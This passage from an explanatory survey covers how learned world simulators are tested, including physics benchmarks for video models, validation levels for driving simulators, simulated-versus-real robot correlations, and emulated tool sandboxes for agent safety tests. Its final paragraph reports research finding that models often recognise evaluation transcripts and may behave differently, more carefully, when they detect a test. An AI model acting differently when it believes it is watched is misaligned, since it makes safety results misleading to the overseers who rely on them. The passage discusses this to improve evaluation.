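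| Video | Drop after 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 s | PSNR | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ball | 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 cm | – | 9.8 m/s² |
| A | 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 cm | 26.2 dB | 9.8 m/s² |
| B | 2.5, 10.0, 22.5 cm | 26.2 dB | 5.0 m/s² |
| Empty box | – | 29.2 dB | – |

In every frame of A and B, 12 pixels are wrongly black and 12 are wrongly white, so the two videos have the same PSNR. They also have the same SSIM, because its windows are usually 11 pixels wide, too small to contain both the ball's real position and the wrong one. A video with no ball scores better than either, since only 12 pixels per frame are wrong. The distance the ball falls in each tenth of a second does distinguish A from B. In B it is 2.5, then 7.5, then 12.5 centimetres, an increase of 5 centimetres each time, which corresponds to an acceleration of 5 m/s².

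Fréchet video distance (FVD) uses a network to turn each video into a list of numbers, then compares the average and spread of these lists for a set of generated videos with those for a set of real ones. The two sets are unmatched, as Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-IQ Verified*, so FVD doesn't compare matching frames. A driving simulator could therefore get a perfect FVD even if it showed real footage of a left turn whenever the user steered right, and of a right turn whenever the user steered left.

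For a ledger or a file system, a tester can require an exact match between the predicted and true states. This catches cases where the reply is correct but the state is wrong, as in EnvSimBench, but it penalises a clock that is one second off as heavily as a missing refund. It also requires a state that the tester can read, and Wang and colleagues found that few learned simulators provide one.

Errors in physical quantities, such as speed or energy, are usually the most informative for a simulator of physical objects. When the output is video, a tracking program has to estimate these quantities, which adds its own errors. Testers can measure those errors by running the tracker on a correct video. Even a good measure can rank models wrongly if it covers only one step, as happened with the robot simulators.

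### Reference programs and known effects

If a trusted program exists, a tester can start both it and the learned simulator from the same state, send them the same actions and compare them at every step. For the ball, the tester could run 1,000 random sequences of fan settings and record when the two positions first differ by more than a centimetre. If the reference is a physical experiment, the tester should run it twice, because no simulator can be expected to match one real run more closely than another real run does.

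Without a reference program, a tester can still change the input in a way whose effect is known and check that the output changes to match. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If we mirror the box by replacing x with 1 − x and reversing the signs of vx and the fan's acceleration, the predicted path should be the mirror image of the original. If we drop the ball from four times the height, the fall should take twice as long. The Manhattan map tests used the same idea, because two routes to the same intersection must allow the same next turns.

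Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, built a benchmark from such relationships. Each of its 529 scenes contains two objects whose motions must be related in a known way. In one type of scene, two blocks of different mass slide down ramps with the same slope and surface. Their acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, θ the slope and μ the friction coefficient. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so the blocks should arrive together. The test needs neither the scale of the scene nor the frame rate. For most of the relationships, the score compares two quantities, F1 and F2, that should be equal:

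```
score = 1 - |F1 - F2| / (|F1| + |F2|)
```

If the blocks arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, the score is 0.8, so a fairly high score is possible despite a large error. The six video generators that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested averaged between 0.15 and 0.42, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. Google's Gemini Omni scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks but 0.30 on balls falling from different heights. Increasing Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 from 2 to 14 billion weights raised its score on the blocks from 0.08 to 0.32 but lowered its score on bouncing balls from 0.27 to 0.18.

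A known-effect test can't detect an error that preserves the relationship being tested. A simulator that always used 5 m/s² for gravity would pass the mirror test. It would also pass the height test, because quadrupling the height doubles the fall time under any constant acceleration. A tester needs at least one real measurement to detect that error.

Because of the coverage gap, tests should also include rare actions and actions that ought to fail, such as closing a robot's gripper on empty air or withdrawing more than a bank account holds. The correct result is often that nothing changes, which is easy to check.

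### Holding out whole conditions

Developers often test a network on a random sample of recordings held out of training. Such a sample covers the same range of situations as the training data, so it can't show how the network performs outside that range. A stricter test removes a whole condition from training, as in the hurricane experiment that left out every storm above category 2.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used this design in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* to test whether video models learn physical laws. They trained networks on up to 3 million clips from a hand-written simulator, showing a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding or a ball thrown sideways. Each network received the first three frames and generated the rest. For constant speed, a network with 310 million weights had a velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the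 training range, close to the 0.010 that the ball-tracking program produced on correct videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427.

More data did not clearly reduce errors outside the training range. A smaller network's errors there were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. A network trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. A network trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

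New combinations of familiar objects were easier. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, four at a time, and kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human raters judged 67 per cent of the generated videos physically implausible when the training set had 6 combinations and 600,000 clips, but 10 per cent when it had 60 combinations and 6 million clips. Variety and quantity increased together, so we can't tell which helped more.

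These networks were small and learned only from the test clips, so their error rates don't apply to current video models. The method is still useful, because a random test sample would have shown only the error of 0.012.

### Filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses 66 real experiments as the reference. The experiments cover solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, and three cameras filmed each one twice. A model receives a written description and up to three seconds of video, or often only the last frame, and generates the next five seconds.

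A program marks the pixels that change in the generated video and compares them with those that change in the real video. Three of the four measures cover where, when and how much things change, and the fourth is ordinary pixel error. A score of 100 per cent means the generated video matches the first real take as well as the second real take does. The original study's main finding was that visual realism and physical understanding were largely uncorrelated.

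Rädsch and colleagues checked the benchmark's 198 test videos and found 69 with unclear descriptions and 59 in which changes unrelated to the experiment affected the score. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the unrelated changes, and changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally. If the two real takes overlap by 0.8 on one measure and the generated video overlaps by 0.4, that measure now contributes 0.5.

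The corrections changed the ranking of the six models Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. The new scoring formula alone didn't change the order, so the descriptions and recordings were responsible. They also found that OpenAI's Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A result for a model that runs on a company's servers may therefore stop being valid without any announcement.

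On the corrected benchmark, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 per cent for the LingBot-Video model in July 2026, just ahead of Cosmos 3 at 39.5. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 per cent for its own model, the highest of 17 in a comparison based on the scores of 16 September. Partly correct videos earn partial credit, so this score is not the percentage of experiments the model gets right. A video can also lose marks for showing a different but equally possible outcome, which is a weakness of any test with a single reference video.

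### WMEval

The models in these tests receive a starting scene and then run without further input, while an interactive simulator has to respond to a user's actions. WMEval, released in October 2026, tests this by running interactive models alongside Unity, a widely used game engine. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WMEVAL*, built nine Unity scenes, including a billiard table, a racing car and a sealed bottle of liquid. Each test works as follows:

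1. The researchers choose a sequence of actions, such as pushing a ball forwards and then left.
2. Unity carries out the actions and records a video along with the exact positions, speeds and collisions.
3. The learned simulator starts from Unity's first frame. An adapter translates the actions into its controls and matches their duration.
4. Computer-vision programs estimate the same quantities from the generated video and compare them with Unity's records.

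Hu and colleagues calibrated these programs by running them on Unity's own videos, for which they already had the right answers.

| Quantity | Result on Unity's own videos |
|---|---|
| Positions of balls and dominoes | Found 98.6–100% of the time, with an error of 0.9–7.2 pixels |
| Time of an impact | Error of up to 0.1 seconds |
| Answers to questions about causes | AI judge 88.4% correct, people 89.5% |
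| Momentum and energy in billiards | Error of 4.9% |
| Depth of objects in a garden | Error as high as 222% |
| Area of liquid in the bottle | Real liquid fills only 44–50% of the area tracked |

The calibration shows which results to disregard. In the garden, Google's Project Genie had a depth error of 118 to 170 per cent, but the program that estimated depth did about as badly on Unity's own video, so the figure is weak evidence about Genie. For the bottle, the researchers trusted measurements of the liquid's surface tilt and sloshing rhythm more than those of its apparent volume.

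Hu and colleagues tested Project Genie, LingBot-World, Matrix-Game 2.0 and 3.0, HY-WorldPlay and Waypoint-1.5, usually with five runs per setting. The paper cites Genie 3 for Project Genie, so its results don't cover Genie 4. The models accept different controls, so many of the tests compare only two or three of them. Hu and colleagues found three recurring gaps.

A simulator can follow a control and still get the consequences wrong. In a scene with a rolling mirrored ball, the motion in Project Genie's and LingBot-World's videos matched the commanded direction almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1. But in the moving parts of the picture, their motion differed from Unity's by 77 and 49 per cent of the size of Unity's motion.

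A domino scene tests a longer chain of events. The player rolls a ball into a support, a platform topples, and a row of dominoes falls. An AI judge answered questions about each stage, such as why the ball began to move. It answered 90 per cent of the questions about single stages correctly for Project Genie's videos and 100 per cent for Unity's. But it found the whole chain correct in 3 of Project Genie's 15 runs, and in 13 of Unity's.

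Unity's chains are correct by definition, so its two failures are evaluation errors. Errors at that rate can't plausibly explain Project Genie's 12 failures. Project Genie's three successes were all in runs where the ball hits the support squarely. The chain broke in all ten runs where the ball should only clip the support, or miss it and hit the dominoes first. Project Genie was the only model with results on this test, so we don't know how common the problem is.

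**A video can look plausible and still be physically wrong.** On the bottle scene, HY-WorldPlay had less than half of Project Genie's image error (an LPIPS of 0.30 compared with 0.62), but it predicted the liquid's tilt no better. It drew the bottle at about half the correct size, yet its image error stayed low because the background, which fills most of the picture, was accurate. The empty box in the falling-ball example scores well for the same reason.

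In billiards, Project Genie and Matrix-Game 2.0 had momentum and energy errors of 27 and 23 per cent, about five times the measurement error. In the racing scene, Project Genie made the commanded turn but ended more than 9 metres from the right place. Matrix-Game 2.0 left the car parked and moved the camera past it.

A model can be consistent in one respect and inconsistent in another. Waypoint-1.5 drew the smoothest and most stable shadows of the six models, but the sun directions inferred from different objects' shadows differed by 98 degrees, the worst result of the six. Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 91 per cent for preserving the main object's appearance in the billiard scene during small camera movements, but 16 per cent after a full turn.

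Some of the differences from Unity may not be mistakes. The first frame doesn't show how heavy a ball is or how much friction the floor has, so a video based on other reasonable values could still have a large error. This objection is weaker for broken causal chains and contradictory shadows, which no mass or friction values would explain. Unity's liquid is a stylised effect, so matching it wouldn't prove that a model can simulate real water.

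### WorldSimProbe and PrimeSim

Robot simulators need stricter tests of contact, because a policy can exploit a simulator that wrongly shows a grasp. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two requirements for any robot simulator: the robot must move as commanded, and objects must respond only to that movement. It tests six open models on more than 18,000 cases from three hand-written simulators, RoboTwin, ManiSkill and LIBERO.

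*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on the LIBERO cases for a new model trained on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 robot platforms. The table compares its scores with the range for the six earlier models. All scores are out of 100.

| Suite | What the tester does | Six earlier models | PrimeSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local action calibration | Changes a command slightly, then by more | 49–77 | 70.2 |
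| Global trajectory coverage | Replays commands from a different task | 42–62 | 67.9 |
| Action-source behaviour | Uses commands from several people and from policies at different stages of training | 44–51 | 72.3 |
| Interaction grounding | Sets up scenes in which the robot should touch nothing | 58–78 | 85.7 |
| Interaction dynamics | Checks for the right kind of contact, such as a push or a pull | 22–25 | 37.1 |

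The calibration suite compares ratios so that models aren't penalized for blurry video. If a small change to a command alters the reference video a third as much as a large change does, it should also alter the generated video a third as much. The next two suites compare the motion of the robot's pixels with their motion in the reference video, and a model scores zero if its robot stays still.

Many models reacted too weakly to changed commands. In the real simulator, ManiSkill, a change of 0.05 made the robot fail consistently at a block-stacking task. The LingBot-VA model kept showing success until the change reached 0.37, and Cosmos-3-Nano until 1.78, about 36 times the correct limit. A policy trained in either model could learn that imprecise movements work.

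In the no-contact tests, the models predicted contacts that never happened. Across all three simulators, the six models scored an average of 75 when the scene contained an extra object that should stay still, 55 when an object lay close to the robot's path, and 39 when the movement looked like a grasp but the commands never made contact possible. The models apparently rely heavily on how a grasp normally looks.

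For interaction dynamics, an AI judge classified each generated video as showing one of eight types of contact. It agreed with people on 93 to 95 per cent of the generated videos that they also checked. The earlier models did best at tapping, with 41 to 57 per cent correct, but none exceeded 1.2 per cent at shaking an object.

PrimeSim's 37.1 is a clear improvement, and random guessing among the eight types would give 12.5, but nearly two thirds of its videos still failed to show the intended contact. Its training data included altered commands and scenes with swapped objects, which resemble the benchmark cases, whereas Co and colleagues trained each earlier model with its standard recipe. We therefore can't tell how much of PrimeSim's lead comes from its design rather than its data. Success rates inside PrimeSim still closely matched those in LIBERO, so a simulator that scores low on one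 measure may still be useful for some purposes.

Co and colleagues also trained policies on videos from three of the earlier models. The policies succeeded 78 to 86 per cent of the time on ordinary movements and 21 to 53 per cent of the time on unusual ones. The more accurate a model was on unfamiliar commands, the more often policies trained on its videos succeeded at unusual movements. A test limited to ordinary movements would have made the three models look almost equally good.

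### When no reference exists

There is no reference program for a landscape that Genie has just generated, or for a machine whose rules nobody knows. Current AI models are unreliable judges of whether the video looks right. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four models on videos that either obeyed or broke a physical law. The best was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In a test by Co and colleagues, an AI judge accepted 92 per cent of videos of unusual robot movements as following the commands, while people accepted 42 per cent.

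Before relying on a judge, a team should test it on videos with known faults. Thozhiyoor and colleagues made such videos in a hand-written simulator by breaking one physical law at a time, which avoids the visual glitches that might reveal that a video was generated. Other evaluators need the same check. Co and colleagues tested a network that infers a robot's commands from video. Even on correct videos, its error was 5.6 times higher for commands from another task than for expert commands, so a low score from such a network may reflect its own weakness rather than the simulator's.

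Known-effect tests need no reference, so a team can run them on any scene whose input it controls. It can also check invariants, such as whether a parked car is still there after the camera turns away and back. These tests can show that a simulator is wrong, but a faulty one may still pass, as the example of half-strength gravity shows. The team therefore also needs some real outcomes, even if it can collect only a few dozen. It should choose them from the situations and actions of the intended use, include some actions that ought to fail, and record the simulator's predictions before it sees the results.

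Tests on simpler scenes that do have a reference are a useful supplement, but their scores are likely too optimistic. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when a scene combined several physical laws than when it involved one, because each stage has to start from the result of the previous one. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones with the same laws.

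## When a verdict reached in a learned simulator counts as evidence

People often run a policy in a simulator to reach a verdict about its performance in the real world, such as "pass", "fail" or "succeeds 80 per cent of the time". Whether the verdict holds there depends on how the simulator responds to every action the policy takes, and on whoever judges the outcome.

### An untested policy in an untested simulator

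Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a learned simulator must pass tests of its own before anyone uses it to test a policy:

1. A verdict is only as reliable as the simulator that produced it.
2. In classical testing, engineers put an unproven policy into a simulator that they built from explicit parts and checked against physics or recordings.
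3. A generative simulator learned its responses from data, and nobody has checked how it responds to the new policy's actions.
4. Its verdicts therefore need evidence of their own before they can support a claim about safety.

The third step depends mainly on the coverage gap, which arises because driving recordings show what human drivers did, while a new policy may act differently. The argument applies to simulators that invent new scenes. Oefinger and colleagues consider the problem less severe for simulators that rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions, because a tester can partly compare the result with the recording.

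Classical simulators also differ from reality, as MuJoCo's soft contacts do, and a team can check either kind by repeating a sample of the trials on a real robot. But the results of checking a hand-written simulator apply to more scenes. An engineer who has verified the code for friction can rely on it in every scene, while a network that gets friction right on one street may get it wrong on the next. This is a better reason to treat the two differently than the one Oefinger and colleagues give, which is that engineers can measure a classical simulator's gap against real data and report it, whereas no recording exists of the futures a generative simulator invents. Their argument is too strong, because a hand-written simulator also computes futures that nobody has recorded.

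Another objection is that some uses of a simulator don't require a trustworthy verdict. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then ran a policy in a simulator based on the video model Veo 2. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team then reproduced both kinds of behaviour on a real robot with props. Because the evidence came from these real trials, the simulator was needed only to find situations worth testing.

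This objection works only for failures, which a team can try to reproduce. When a simulator finds no failures, there is nothing to reproduce. The argument therefore matters most when someone wants to use a simulated pass as evidence that a policy is safe.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels. A simulator must meet the requirements of each before it can reach the next.

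| Level | What the simulator's developers must show | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video is coherent and stable | Scores for visual quality |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to different outcomes | Generated runs that follow the commanded actions |
| L2, envelope-declared | Responses are valid within stated conditions and a stated length of run | Checks against real behaviour, a limit on the length of runs, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
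| L3, failure-attributable | A tester can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for assigning blame, calibrated on real failures |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Policies that do well in the simulator do well in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

Suppose a company wants to test emergency braking. At L0, the street looks real. At L1, the car slows down when the policy brakes. At L2, its stopping distance matches measurements on dry roads, and the simulator returns no result for icy ones. At L3, if the car hits a pedestrian, the company can tell whether the policy braked too late or the simulator moved the pedestrian two metres between frames. At L4, policies that avoid collisions in the simulator also avoid them on a test track.

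Levels below L2 support no claim about the real world. L2 and L3 are hard to reach at present because, as Oefinger and colleagues note, no general method exists for defining a simulator's valid range and detecting inputs outside it, and real failure data are scarce. They also haven't established that the levels are in the right order. Several robotics teams have measured the correlation that L4 requires, but they lacked a detector for out-of-range inputs and a procedure for assigning blame, so their simulators don't reach L4 under the ladder's rules. Their direct comparisons with real trials are still better evidence than anything L2 or L3 alone would provide.

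### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two open driving simulators, Vista and Epona. They used 400 clips from public driving recordings, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning or stopping. For each clip, they gave the simulator a path to follow, and it generated the video. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video. On real clips, that network's estimates of the car's position were off by 0.77 metres on average, and it identified about 94 per cent of manoeuvres correctly.

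| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A variant more sensitive to faults in motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Car carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Car finished within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

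Epona followed commands more accurately than Vista and for twice as long, although Vista's video looked better. The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of a US traffic lane. An emergency stop from 50 kilometres an hour takes about two seconds at a typical braking rate, so Vista's average error exceeds the limit before the car could stop.

Both simulators pass L1, because they did better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight manoeuvres. That is a low bar, since Vista carried out the wrong manoeuvre two thirds of the time. Neither completed L2. Oefinger and colleagues compared the car's path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, and neither simulator had a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

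The comparison is slightly uneven because the Vista videos came from an existing benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves. Two models are also too few to show how often appearance and control diverge. But *GigaWorld-1* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for robot arms from more than 324,000 test runs with seven simulators on eight tasks. Consistency over long runs and accurate response to the robot's commands mattered more for judging policies than short-term visual realism.

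### Accreditation and the law on driving tests

Engineers already have a procedure for accepting a simulator, called verification, validation and accreditation. Accreditation is the formal decision that a simulator is good enough for a stated use. Oefinger and colleagues apply it to policy testing, where the fidelity that matters is how accurately the simulator responds to the policy's actions.

Oefinger and colleagues also draw on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that is working as designed. They adopt its treatment of unfamiliar conditions as a source of risk. The designers of a conventional driving system choose its operating limits, but the limits of a learned simulator depend on its training data, so someone has to estimate them.

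Vehicle law is starting to require that virtual testing be credible. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and the requirements for credible testing include validated virtual environments. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. This wording covers virtual testing in general, so the criteria presumably apply to learned simulators too.

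The rules set few fixed thresholds. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. A proposal from 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This documented scope is close to the declared range in L2, but the proposal doesn't include a detector that refuses inputs outside the range.

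Officials are also considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a workshop held in May. Afterwards, the participants still had to agree on how to handle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The original text contained principles for assessing the credibility of virtual tests, including their accuracy and fitness for purpose. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

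The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement under which the UN forum issues global technical regulations, including a companion to the new driving rules. These regulations bind US manufacturers only if the United States writes them into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion requires virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone would not be enough.

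### Simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers have done the most to compare simulated verdicts with real ones. They usually report a Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the scores.

| Simulator | Policies | Test | Pearson correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Veo-based simulator | 8 | 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Strong across policies; 0.86 for one policy across altered conditions |
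| Interactive World Simulator | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starting positions each | 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 simulated runs | 0.989 |
| Runway's GWM-1 | 8 | 1,450 simulated runs | 0.95 |

DeepMind's team compared its simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. People judged every simulated run, which lasted eight seconds. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or replaced the object the robot had to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that a new object would hurt the best policy most and the toys least, but the correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real results comes from only a few conditions. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made it harder to tell them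 apart.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed et al., 2026) compares how robot policies score in a learned simulator and in reality on four tasks, including grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. All starting positions fell within the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the results don't show how the simulator would do in unfamiliar scenes.

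RoboWorld and GWM-1 both used RoboArena, a benchmark that collects real trials of one type of robot from many places. *RoboWorld* started each simulated run from the first images of a real trial and let the policy act for 30 seconds. GPT-4o then scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5, which gave partial credit when, for example, the robot picked up the right object and the simulator then made it disappear. With only pass or fail scores, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of Nvidia H100 computing time.

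In Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, people did the scoring, with about ten raters for each run.

These results are impressive, but eight policies is a small sample. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.94 to nearly 1 for RoboWorld and from 0.74 to 0.99 for GWM-1. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ greatly in quality. A team choosing between two similar versions of one policy needs to know whether the simulator can detect a difference of a few percentage points, which an overall correlation doesn't show.

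RoboWorld also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The simulated scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The ranking hardly changed, but nobody knows whether it should have, because no robot had worked in those places.

WorldGym, an earlier system from Stanford, New York University and Google DeepMind, produced a lower figure. *WorldGym* describes simulated and real success rates as highly correlated in its abstract, and Paper Notes' summary, also titled *WorldGym*, gives a correlation of 0.78. Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable, partly because they are calculated over different things. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's test with three policies on 17 tasks and calculated the correlation over the 51 pairs of policy and task. Each pair had only ten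 starting images, so its success rate is much less certain than an average over hundreds of runs. This uncertainty tends to lower the correlation even if the simulator is accurate.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A perfect correlation is compatible with a dangerous error. Suppose a simulator halves every policy's failure rate:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
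| A | 2% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 4% |

The simulator ranks the policies in the right order, and both correlations are exactly 1. But if the company accepts policies that fail at most 3 per cent of the time in the simulator, it will accept policy B, which fails 4 per cent of the time in reality.

DeepMind's team used another measure, mean maximum rank violation, which has the same limitation. It compares each policy with those the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest difference in real success rate, and averages these differences over all policies. If the simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 60 and 50 per cent and ranks a third correctly, the result is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 7 percentage points. In the table above it is zero, because the simulator ranked all the policies in the correct order.

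The ladder has this weakness too, because L4 requires only a correlation, which a simulator that halved every failure rate could satisfy. A team that needs a pass/fail verdict should also compare the simulated failure rates with the real ones. If the simulator halves every rate, the team can correct for this by doubling the simulated rates, but it has to run enough real trials to find that factor and check that it is the same for every policy.

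The first version of WorldGym shows that the error can vary a great deal. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video simulator partly on runs of the OpenVLA policy in LIBERO, the benchmark that served as ground truth. They then tested OpenVLA and three versions of it with random noise added to their actions. The first row of the table averages four sets of tasks.

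| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues concluded that the simulator preserved the ranking, and it did among the three noisy policies. But the slightly noisy version scored higher in the video simulator than the original policy, OpenVLA, although its real success rate was 58 points lower. The estimates are uncertain enough that the reversed order could be due to chance, but the simulator did not reproduce that gap. It scored the policy it had trained on too low and generated false successes for unfamiliar actions.

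The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that a simulator's agreement with reality depends on the policies tested, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator. When a team measures the correlation between simulated and real results, it should therefore include some policies that behave differently from those in the training data, including bad ones.

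### Ten thousand scenarios

A simulator can get the overall failure rate right and still be wrong about individual scenarios. Suppose a driving policy faces 10,000 scenarios and would fail 100 of them in reality. The simulator detects 70 of these failures but also reports failures in 99 scenarios where the policy would not have failed in reality.

| | Simulator reports a failure | Simulator reports a pass | Total |
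|---|---|---|---|
| Policy would really fail | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Policy would really pass | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 169 | 9,831 | 10,000 |

The simulator gives the correct verdict in 98.7 per cent of scenarios, but a program that always reported a pass would be correct in 99 per cent. Only 70 of the 169 failures it reports, or 41 per cent, are real. The simulator wrongly fails just 1 per cent of the safe scenarios, but there are so many safe scenarios that these false alarms outnumber the real failures it finds.

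Engineers can find the 99 false alarms by investigating every reported failure, which wastes time but doesn't put a dangerous car on the road. The 30 missed failures are worse because they are among 9,831 passes that nobody has a particular reason to check. If the engineers repeated 1,000 randomly chosen passes from that group on a test track, they would expect to find only about three failures.

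The missed failures also matter more as the policy improves. Suppose the engineers fix all 70 real failures that the simulator found, without causing new ones. The simulator misses all 30 real failures that remain, so its miss rate has risen from 30 to 100 per cent. A simulator's record on earlier versions of a policy may therefore overstate how well it will test the next one.

### The Waymo World Model

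Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, says it uses a learned simulator mainly for rare events, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road, a flooded street or a driver going the wrong way. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduced the simulator in February. Waymo adapted it from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator generates both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers.

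Engineers can change what Waymo's car does, rearrange the road and other traffic, or change the weather or time of day with a written description. By changing the car's actions, they can start from a real drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had continued instead of giving way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

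Waymo says the model creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark" and helps its cars prepare for rare dangers. The announcement supports this with example videos and interactive lidar scenes. It gives no error rates, no test of how accurately other road users respond to the car, and no comparison of simulated verdicts with real ones. On the ladder, the examples show good quality at L0 and illustrate control at L1. Waymo may have much stronger evidence internally, but outsiders can't judge the model's verdicts from these examples.

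In its announcement, Waymo compares its model favourably with simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive. Images from those simulators break down when the car strays too far from the original route, whereas Waymo's model continues to produce a realistic scene. That is useful for exploring alternatives, but engineers could tell from the broken images that they had left the range of the recording, and with realistic images they need another way to tell.

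Waymo is well placed to test the model. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February, so it could hold out real near misses from training, start the simulator a few seconds before each one and compare the simulated outcome with what happened. This would work for hard braking or a cyclist who swerves, which happen often enough for such a comparison. For a tornado or an elephant, the company would have to validate parts of the scene separately, such as the lidar readings from a large animal or the car's grip on a wet road.

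Another option is to have the network simulate less. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates a car's sensor data inside a conventional simulator, while other parts of that simulator handle traffic and physics. A collision verdict then doesn't depend on the network's prediction of where the cars are, although an unrealistic image could still change how the policy acts.

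### Safety tests with simulated tools

Safety researchers face the same problem when they test AI agents with tools that a language model simulates. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, ToolEmu. GPT-4 simulated tools such as a bank account or an email service, and another language model judged whether the agent had done something harmful. The test had 144 cases and 36 sets of tools.

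People who checked the reported failures judged that 68.8 per cent would be valid in the real world, so nearly a third were false alarms. This is the same kind of figure as the 41 per cent in the driving example, and it doesn't show how many real failures the test missed.

Newer simulated tools still make mistakes that could affect a safety verdict, such as replying correctly but getting the state wrong, as seen in EnvSimBench. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the simulated bank confirms the payment but doesn't record it. The agent checks the account, sees that the invoice is still unpaid and pays again. A judge may then report a dangerous double payment that would not have happened with a real bank. A judge may also miss harm if an agent deletes a shared folder and the simulator later still returns a file from it.

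The agent may also notice that the tools are not real. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. The transcripts came from many kinds of test, so these figures don't measure recognition of simulated tools alone. But an agent that recognises a test could behave more carefully than it would in real use, and a pass would then be misleading even if every simulated reply were correct.

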